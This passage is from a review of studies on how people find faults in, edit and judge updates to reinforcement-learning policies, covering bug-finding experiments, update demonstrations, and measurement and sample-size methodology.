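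The experiment used a simple strategy game built in StarCraft II. Two players buy buildings that produce soldiers, who march along two lanes and attack the other player's bases. The 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience with strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. Thirty-three of them, chosen at random, used AAR/AI, and the other 32 worked without it.

Both groups watched the same game, which the agent lost. The replay paused at two of the agent's decisions, and participants had 10 to 40 minutes for each decision. They predicted the agent's move and then watched it. Next they saw a diagram of the agent's reasoning, where they marked and described anything that looked wrong.

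The AAR/AI group also had to say why each problem occurred and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another and could label the problems they found. The comparison group could move around the diagram freely.

### A readable search tree, but not a readable policy

The agent's policy was not readable. It used neural networks to rank possible moves, predict the next game state and estimate the chance of winning. The agent used these predictions to build a search tree of what might happen over the next two rounds, then chose the move with the best outcome against strong replies.

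A search tree shows the futures the agent evaluated for one decision, while a decision tree like the one in Overcooked contains the rules for every decision. Participants could see that the agent predicted a win after a certain move, but not how the networks had produced that prediction.

The ten bugs in the study were errors in these predictions. In one, a damaged base regained health, which the game's rules do not allow. In another, the agent predicted 21 marines in a lane where its buildings could have produced only four. The errors came from the trained networks, but the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten because people in pilot tests rarely noticed the subtler ones. They left one bug unchanged, a single missing marine, and nobody in the comparison group found it.

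The diagram also made the search easier by showing only five of the 20 moves the agent had considered, chosen so that all the bugs were visible. In an earlier case study, *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021), five of the system's own developers and designers searched much larger trees for about four hours. They had the most success looking in lost games, just before the agent's estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped. Lam and colleagues compare searching without such clues to looking for a needle in a haystack.

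After the team found one base that regained health, they wrote a script to look for the same error elsewhere. The error appeared in four of six lost games, just before the defeat. But there was no rule to correct, so Lam and colleagues suggest training the agent more on situations where its bases are badly damaged.

### Scoring the bug reports

Khanna and colleagues measured recall, the share of the ten bugs that a person found, and precision, the share of their reports that were correct. Each bug was worth two points, one for marking the right place and up to one for describing the problem. If a person earned $P$ points from $R$ reports, then

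$$\text{recall}=\frac{P}{10\times 2},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{P}{2R}.$$

For example, someone who earned 6 points from 12 reports would have a recall of 30% and a precision of 25%.

Participants earned points for each bug only once, so a second correct report of the same bug lowered their precision. Reporting a real weakness that was not among the ten bugs, such as a poor strategy, also lowered it. Reports that lowered precision were therefore not necessarily false alarms.

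| | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per person | 13.2 | 6.3 | t(63) = 5.78, p < 0.0001 |
| Average recall | 23.3% | 8.0% | t(55.7) = 4.55, p < 0.0001 |
| Average precision | 17.9% | 11.6% | t(63) = 2.04, p = 0.046 |

In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, average recall was about three times as high with AAR/AI as without it. They say that people using AAR/AI were almost six times as likely to find any given bug, but that figure, 5.889, is an odds ratio, which can be much larger than the ratio of the probabilities. The odds are the number of people who find a bug divided by the number who miss it. If 4 people in 10 find a bug with AAR/AI and 1 in 10 without it, the odds are 4/6 and 1/9. The odds ratio is then 6, although people are only four times as likely to find the bug.

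This is still a large improvement, and the AAR/AI group's precision was also higher, so it did not succeed just by reporting everything. But the group spent significantly more time on both decisions (p = 0.025 and p = 0.013), so the comparison group might have found more bugs if encouraged to keep looking. The experiment also cannot show whether the questions, the fixed order or the labels helped most.

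Participants who used labels about counting, game concepts or the agent's predictions tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.54. One wrote that "the total marines are 9 but it only shows 6 in the game area". These labels may have helped people notice patterns, but people who found more bugs also had more to label.

Even with AAR/AI, participants missed more than three-quarters of the available points. They also did not have to show that a bug had caused the agent's defeat. Someone repairing a policy needs to make that connection, because otherwise they could fix a real error without solving the original problem.

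### Giving up the right explanation

A smaller study looked more closely at how people test their ideas about a fault. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023) built a faulty driving agent by combining two trained agents. The first drove normally until a certain event, such as being in a particular lane with another car nearby, when the second took over and tried to hit other cars. Thirteen people who had taken at least one AI or machine-learning course tried to identify the event by watching video clips, without access to the policy's rules.

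Eight participants could request clips of particular situations, such as those in which the car changed lanes. Six of the eight revised their first guess, and four of these six reached a better answer. The other five participants saw a fixed set of 40 clips that an algorithm had chosen as important moments. Three of them rejected the correct explanation in favour of a more general one that was only partly right. Amitai and colleagues also report that only one person in this group changed their first guess, so some of the three may have considered the correct explanation without settling on it.

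A partly correct explanation can lead to a harmful edit. If the fault occurs only in lane 2 behind another car, someone who blames lane 2 alone might also change how the agent drives there when the road is clear. The study had too few participants for a reliable comparison, but it shows why people need to be able to test a suspected fault before editing.

### Would readable rules help to find the fault?

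In the Pong experiments, Delfosse and colleagues found their agent's fault by reading its decision tree, which suggests that people can find faults this way. However, these researchers were experts examining their own agent. Khanna and colleagues gave both of their groups the same diagram, so their experiment does not show whether seeing the agent's reasoning helped.

The bugs in the strategy game were also easier to recognise than many faulty rules would be. A base that regains health is clearly wrong to anyone who knows the game. The warehouse cart's 10% battery threshold doesn't break any rule, and a reader can't tell it is too low without knowing how much power the trip back takes. People can miss even a logical impossibility, as did the person who wrote the Highway condition that could never be true.

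Other faults lie outside the rules, so a person could read every rule and find nothing wrong. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, plan to test explanation methods on deliberately broken agents, including one that cools a data centre using a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high.

People can also find faults in unreadable policies if they see well-chosen examples. Rachum and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a Space Invaders agent that could not see the position of its own ship. When non-experts saw altered game scenes in which the agent would have chosen differently, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%.

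How a system presents its rules may matter as much as whether people can read them. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the model's workings corrected its large errors better when they had to estimate each price before seeing the model, perhaps because they had already noticed what was unusual about the apartment. A policy editor could similarly ask users what the agent should do before showing them its rules, but none of these studies tested this with a policy.

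Rachum and colleagues plan a benchmark that would measure how much each explanation method helps with repairs. A language-model coding agent would try to fix a broken policy, and the score would be the policy's performance afterwards. In baseline runs, the agent would have no explanation method. They have not published results yet, and they acknowledge that what helps a language model may not help a person.

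### Four ways to show an update

Once a policy has changed, someone has to decide whether to keep the new version. Solomon and colleagues studied this decision with 280 people recruited online. Their agent moved around a small board, gaining points for collecting blue and green balls and losing points for collecting red balls, entering lava or taking extra steps.

In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the system proposed one of six ready-made policies as an update. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that updates could make the agent worse. The groups differed in what they saw:

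| Group | People | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 69 | None; the system accepted every update |
| Same board | 62 | The board on which the person had corrected the agent |
| Random board | 76 | A board drawn at random from a set of 18 |
| Contrast board | 73 | A board chosen to make the difference between the two policies' scores as large as possible |

The researchers judged each choice by which policy scored higher on the board where the person had given corrections, and separately by which had the higher average score across the 18 boards. An update could raise the score on that one board but lower the average.

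### When the update made the agent worse

Accepting every update was right 74% of the time on the board with the corrections and 65% of the time across all 18 boards. This is a useful baseline because a demonstration is worth the effort only if people choose better than this.

Across all boards, the contrast-board group chose correctly significantly more often than the same-board group (p = 0.003), the random-board group (p < 0.0001) and the group with no demonstration (p < 0.0001). On the board with the corrections, the same-board group was the most accurate, but its lead over accepting every update was not significant (p = 0.088). Solomon and colleagues give exact percentages for the same-board and contrast-board groups when they separate helpful updates from harmful ones:

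| Correct choices | Same board | Contrast board |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful updates, judged on the board with the corrections | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Harmful updates, judged across all 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

The same-board group therefore accepted 58% of the harmful updates despite the warning. They may have judged what they saw correctly, because a policy can improve on one board and get worse on most others. A person who tests an edit only in the situation that prompted it also risks accepting a harmful change.

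The difference for harmful updates is large (p = 0.0002), but it is based on fairly few choices. The published percentages and test statistic match 56 correct choices out of 77 in the contrast-board group and 29 out of 69 in the same-board group. The tests also treated each choice as independent, although one person could make several, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest.

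The choices affected participants' final policies, which averaged 9.77 points across the 18 boards in the contrast-board group, 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 with no demonstration. But participants thought the same-board demonstrations showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent.

Contrast boards would be harder to use outside the laboratory, because the system has to score both policies with the correct reward to find the board where their scores differ most. A system that can do this on enough boards could reject harmful updates without asking anyone. But the household robot's owner may want to judge an update because no such score exists.

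The most striking example can also be misleading. Suppose a new policy gains half a point on each of 17 boards and loses five points on an 18th. It is better on average, but the demonstration would show the board where it does much worse. This may be useful if the loss is a collision, but not if the person wants to know how the policy usually performs.

### Would readable rules help to judge the change?

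Readable rules could in principle help people choose what to test, but Solomon and colleagues did not study this directly, since they showed participants no rules. If someone raises the warehouse cart's battery threshold from 10% to 25%, the rules show that its immediate choice changes only when the charge is between those values and no obstacle is in the way. A program could pick test situations from that range, such as a cart at 20% charge with a parcel on board, without scoring them first.

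The person would still have to run both versions to see whether the new choice is better. If an update rewrites most of the policy, as a new instruction could in the racing experiment, the two versions may also differ in too many situations for anyone to review.

Readable rules might make people less careful. "Go up if there is a diver" sounds like a sensible instruction for the submarine in Seaquest, and someone who agrees with it may not check whether the submarine survives the trip to the surface.

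## What counted as success across the studies

Six of the experiments tested whether changes to a policy or robot program improved it. They differ in who made the changes and what the changed version had to beat, so their results can't simply be added together.

| Study | Who edited | What they edited | Compared with | Main measures | Editing time | Held-out test | Side effects counted | People |
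|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paleja and colleagues, Overcooked | Participants | Learned tree policy | Short retraining, unedited trees, neural network | Team score, ratings | Not reported | No | No | 50 (10 edited) |
| Kohler and colleagues, Atari | The researchers | Programs distilled from networks | Unedited programs | Rescue rate, game score | Not reported | Modified game, Pong only | No | No outside editors |
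| Zhu and colleagues, racing | Participants, through instructions | Driving program that imitates them | Network trained on demonstrations alone | Average speed, ratings | Whole session only | Yes | No | 34 (17 gave instructions) |
| Styrud and colleagues, BETR-GUI | Participants, most with an assistant | Robot behaviour trees | Manual editing, reduced assistants, assistant alone | Score with penalties, ratings | Fixed at 15 minutes | No | No | 60 |
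| Paxton and colleagues, CoSTAR (2018) | Participants | Their own robot plans | Other sets of robot actions | Task success, time, ratings | Yes | For some plans | No | 35 |
| Abdollahi and colleagues, POLIS | A search algorithm | Participants' game programs | The same programs before the search | Game score | Computer time only | Unclear | No | 27 authors |

The Overcooked study was the only one in which people outside the research team directly edited a policy that came from reinforcement learning. None of the six studies counted side effects, although the researchers could have done so in simulation for the Atari and racing programs without recruiting anyone else.

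### Task scores

A task score combines several outcomes in one number. In Overcooked's Optional Collaboration kitchen, for example, a team could earn 150 points by delivering either three mixed soups or five plain ones.

The editor was meant to make the partner more cooperative, but the editing group's gains in this kitchen don't show whether the edits did so. Counting mixed soups would have measured cooperation more directly.

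The BETR-GUI score also depends on how much weight each penalty gets. Styrud and colleagues set the weights by hand and checked some basic properties, for example that a large tree that solves the task scores better than a small tree that fails. Other weights with the same properties could have made the assistant's 61-point advantage larger or smaller.

An average score can also hide how many people succeeded. People who edited by hand averaged 30.2, with a standard deviation of 35.1. The figures would be almost the same if 20 of the 60 people had done well, scoring 80, and the other 40 had achieved very little, scoring 5. Reporting the number of completed tasks alongside the score would help show whether the results were split like this.

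### The rate of one chosen behaviour

Kohler and colleagues judged their Seaquest edit by how often the submarine rescued at least one diver, which rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. This rate doesn't measure how many divers were rescued, so it could rise sharply while the total barely changed. For example, if the original program rescued five divers whenever it rescued any, and the edited program never rescued more than one, then in 100 games the original would save 93 divers and the edited program 98 or 99.

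These diver numbers are invented, and the edit may have helped much more. A rate like this works best when a single occurrence matters, such as the warehouse cart hitting a person during a shift. If the aim is to rescue as many divers as possible, the average number rescued is more informative.

### Performance in unseen conditions

In their held-out test, Zhu and colleagues ran each person's final driving policy 518 times: 470 on new tracks, 46 from difficult starting positions and only 2 with noise in the controls. The instruction group's largest lead, 11.0 units of speed, came from those 2 noise runs per policy. More runs would make the measurement of each policy more precise, but the study would still have only 34 people.

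The held-out tests also covered only the final policies. A late instruction could have made a car faster on the familiar track but slower on others without anyone noticing. To find such side effects, the researchers would have to test the policy on the new tracks before and after each instruction.

In BETR-GUI, Styrud and colleagues wanted participants to build trees that could react to changes, so they left out a type of node that remembers which steps the robot has completed. But each task started the same way every time, and no test moved an object while the robot was working, so a participant could earn a high score with a tree that would fail if a cube started a few centimetres further away.

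### Time, including people who never finish

Of the six studies, only the CoSTAR experiment reports how long people took to adapt a policy or program. Such times can be misleading if they exclude people who never finish.

Zhu and colleagues recruited 39 people, but four did not finish the study, for personal reasons or because of technical problems unrelated to the method. Leaving such people out is reasonable if their reasons are unrelated to the method, but leaving out people who run out of time or give up because a method is too hard makes that method look faster than it is.

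In this invented example, ten people repair a policy by editing it and ten by correcting the agent's behaviour. Everyone has 15 minutes.

| | Editing | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Their times in minutes | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| Average for those who finished | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| Average if unfinished attempts count as 15 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
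| Median for all ten people | 8.5 | 9.5 |

Among those who finished, editing looks more than three minutes faster. But four editors didn't repair the policy in time, and counting their full 15 minutes removes the advantage. The resulting average of 9.9 minutes measures the time people spent within the limit, not the time they would have needed, because the four might have finished after 16 minutes or never.

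The median avoids this problem as long as more than half of the people finish, because it doesn't depend on the exact times of the slowest people. It still favours editing here, since the editors who succeeded were quick. A study should therefore report both the share of people who finished and a typical time.

Some people leave early for unrelated reasons, for example because their computer crashes. Researchers can still use the time these people spent working, with a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It calculates the share of people who have not yet finished at time $t$:

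$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Here $t_i$ is a time at which someone finishes, $d_i$ is the number of people who finish at $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still working just before $t_i$.

Suppose three of ten people finish within five minutes, which leaves 70% unfinished. One person's computer crashes after six minutes, so six people are still working. When one of them finishes after eight minutes, the estimated unfinished share falls to 0.7 × 5/6, or about 58%. Excluding the person whose computer crashed would give 56%, and counting them as still working would give 60%.

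The method assumes that people who leave early would have been as likely to finish as those who stay. This is plausible after a computer crash but not when someone gives up in frustration. A person who gives up should count as unfinished until the end of the time limit.

The same applies to someone who stops after three minutes, convinced that the policy works, if their edit then fails the held-out test. Otherwise, a method that encourages overconfidence would appear fast. This kind of mistake is a realistic concern, because many people who wrote programs for the POLIS experiment submitted one that was worse than an earlier version.

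### Ratings

People may give similar ratings to policies that perform very differently. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, Paleja and colleagues found no significant differences in how the five groups rated the teamwork, although the network group had clearly higher best scores.

Ratings can also move in the opposite direction to performance. In BETR-GUI, people scored slightly higher with an assistant that lacked either the planner or the language model than with no assistant, but rated both versions less usable. None of these differences was statistically significant, but bad advice may have made people suspicious of the assistant.

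Such ratings are useful for improving an editing tool, because people are unlikely to keep using one they distrust. They are weaker evidence about whether an edit worked, especially when the raters have not edited anything themselves, as with the 19 practitioners who rated the Pong policies.

### Measuring readability without people

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose a way to compare policies without human participants. They point out that user studies are expensive, need varied participants and raise ethical questions. Researchers also disagree about what "interpretable" means, so a result may hold only for one group of users, one application and one definition.

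They replace users with two measurements:

- **The time a computer takes to choose an action** stands for the effort of working through one decision by hand.
- **The size of the policy in bytes** stands for the effort of reading all of it.

A large tree can do well on time and badly on size, because each decision follows only one path through the tree.

Both measurements depend on how the policy is coded. In the earlier Atari experiments, a 64-node Pong policy took about 10 microseconds per decision as a Python program, while the tree behind it took about 204 microseconds in a standard software library's format. The 2025 method therefore first rewrites every policy as plain Python, with each calculation written out in full and no operations that handle many numbers at once.

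The researchers distilled neural networks into about 40,000 policies, which were trees, simple equations or much smaller networks. Trees were easier to follow than small networks when measured by time, which agrees with earlier user studies. But a small network could beat a tree with a similar number of parameters when the measure was size. No type of policy gave the best balance of readability and performance in every task, with a tree doing best in Pong and a small network in Lunar Lander.

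The method can compare more policies than any user study could, so it can help researchers choose which ones to show to people. Its measurements agree with earlier studies of how well people understand models, but this doesn't show that they predict successful edits. Both are meant to capture how hard it is to follow a policy's calculations, rather than how hard it is to change them.

Replacing "Enemy.y" with "Ball.y" repairs the Pong program, makes it one byte shorter and should leave its speed almost unchanged. Measurements of size and speed would therefore barely distinguish the faulty program from the repaired one. They also could not show whether a reader would notice that the faulty program used the enemy's position instead of the ball's.

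Judging programs by size can even favour ones that are harder to edit. Kohler and colleagues print an example in which the features have names such as "s[0]" and "s[1]". These take up fewer bytes than "battery_charge", but an editor who wants to raise the cart's battery threshold has to know which feature is the battery charge. To find out whether people can edit a policy, researchers still have to give them a faulty one and test their repairs.

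### Other differences between the groups

Even with a good measure, a comparison can be unfair if the groups differ in more than how they change the policy. In Overcooked, the tree initially performed much worse than the neural network. Comparing each group's improvement instead of its final score would not fully solve this, because a weak policy has more room to improve.

The researchers could have used an earlier version of the network that performed about as well as the tree, or looked for a task where trees do not start out worse than networks. In the 2025 experiments, trees tended to outperform the other small policies in Atari games, while small networks tended to do better in simpler control tasks.

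Editing and retraining also got unequal amounts of time in Overcooked. Giving both methods the same limit would be fairer, but the result would still depend on the limit, because a person may run out of ideas after 20 minutes while an algorithm may keep improving the policy all night. Researchers could test the policies after 15 minutes, an hour and a night, and report separately how much of that time a person had to work.

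Computing power matters too, because a faster computer can try more changes in the same time. Styrud and colleagues therefore had all participants use the same laptop.

In the racing experiment, the two groups differed in both the teaching method and the kind of policy, and the researchers' later analyses only partly separated the two. A cleaner experiment would have four groups:

| | Change the rules | Give corrections and retrain |
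|---|---|---|
| **Tree policy** | Edit the tree | Retrain the tree |
| **Neural network** | Add rules on top of the network | Retrain the network |

People can't edit rules inside a neural network, but the overlays of Brawer and colleagues would make the bottom-left group possible. Comparing the columns would show the effects of the method, and comparing the rows those of the policy type. If editing helped only with trees, the columns would differ more in the top row.

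The people who edited the Atari programs had also designed them. Kohler and colleagues set out to test whether "experts" could interpret and modify the programs, but conclude that the programs can be "edited by humans". Their results support only the narrower claim about experts. All three edits they report worked, but they chose the games and faults themselves and do not say whether they tried other edits, so the results don't establish a success rate, even for experts.

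### How many people a study needs

Ten people per group, as in Overcooked, are enough to detect only very large differences. Researchers usually call a difference significant if a result at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real difference. They also usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a real difference of a given size. With $n$ people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that meets both standards is roughly

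$$d\approx(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},$$

where $d$ is measured in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold for a two-sided test and 0.84 from the 80% power. For $n=10$, the formula gives 1.25. A correction for small samples raises this to about 1.3.

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 1.3 standard deviations means the average editor does better than about 90% of the other group. Few changes to a user interface are likely to have such a large effect. If the real difference were half a standard deviation, a study with ten people per group would detect it less than 20% of the time, and reaching 80% power would require 64 people per group.

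The Overcooked study compared five groups, which makes ten possible pairs. The researchers used stricter thresholds to allow for this, so a difference had to be larger to count as significant. Where they found no significant difference between editing and retraining, either method could still be considerably better.

Small studies also tend to overestimate the differences they find. With ten people per group, the observed difference must be at least 0.94 standard deviations to be significant. If the real difference is 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result in the right direction will be nearly twice that or more.

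The racing study had 17 people per group, which gave it 80% power to detect only differences of about one standard deviation or larger. On the familiar track, one standard deviation was nearly 12 units of speed, and the groups differed by 1.9.

Success rates usually require even more people, because each person contributes only a yes or a no. Suppose 60% of people can repair a policy with one method and 80% with another. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

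$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\times\frac{0.6\times0.4+0.8\times0.2}{(0.8-0.6)^2}\approx 78.$$

More exact formulas give slightly different answers, so about 80 people per group is a sensible target. With ten people per group, even a difference of four successes versus nine would not quite be significant (p = 0.057 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples).

In the CoSTAR experiment, six of the nine people with the simplest commands adapted their plan successfully, compared with all nine who had SmartMove. The difference may be real, but the success rates alone are weak evidence for it (p = 0.21).

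Styrud and colleagues planned their sample size in advance by simulating the experiment, and concluded that 60 people would give 80% power to detect small to medium effects. They also publicly registered their hypotheses and planned analyses, which makes it harder to choose a favourable measure after seeing the results.

All 60 participants tried both manual editing and the full assistant. This design needs fewer people because comparing participants with themselves removes much of the variation in skill. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 128 people in total with two separate groups, but only 34 if everyone uses both methods and the correlation between people's two scores is 0.5.

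People who try several methods learn from their first attempt, so researchers have to vary the order of the methods, as Styrud and colleagues did. A policy-editing study would also have to give people a different fault for each method, or they could reuse their first diagnosis.
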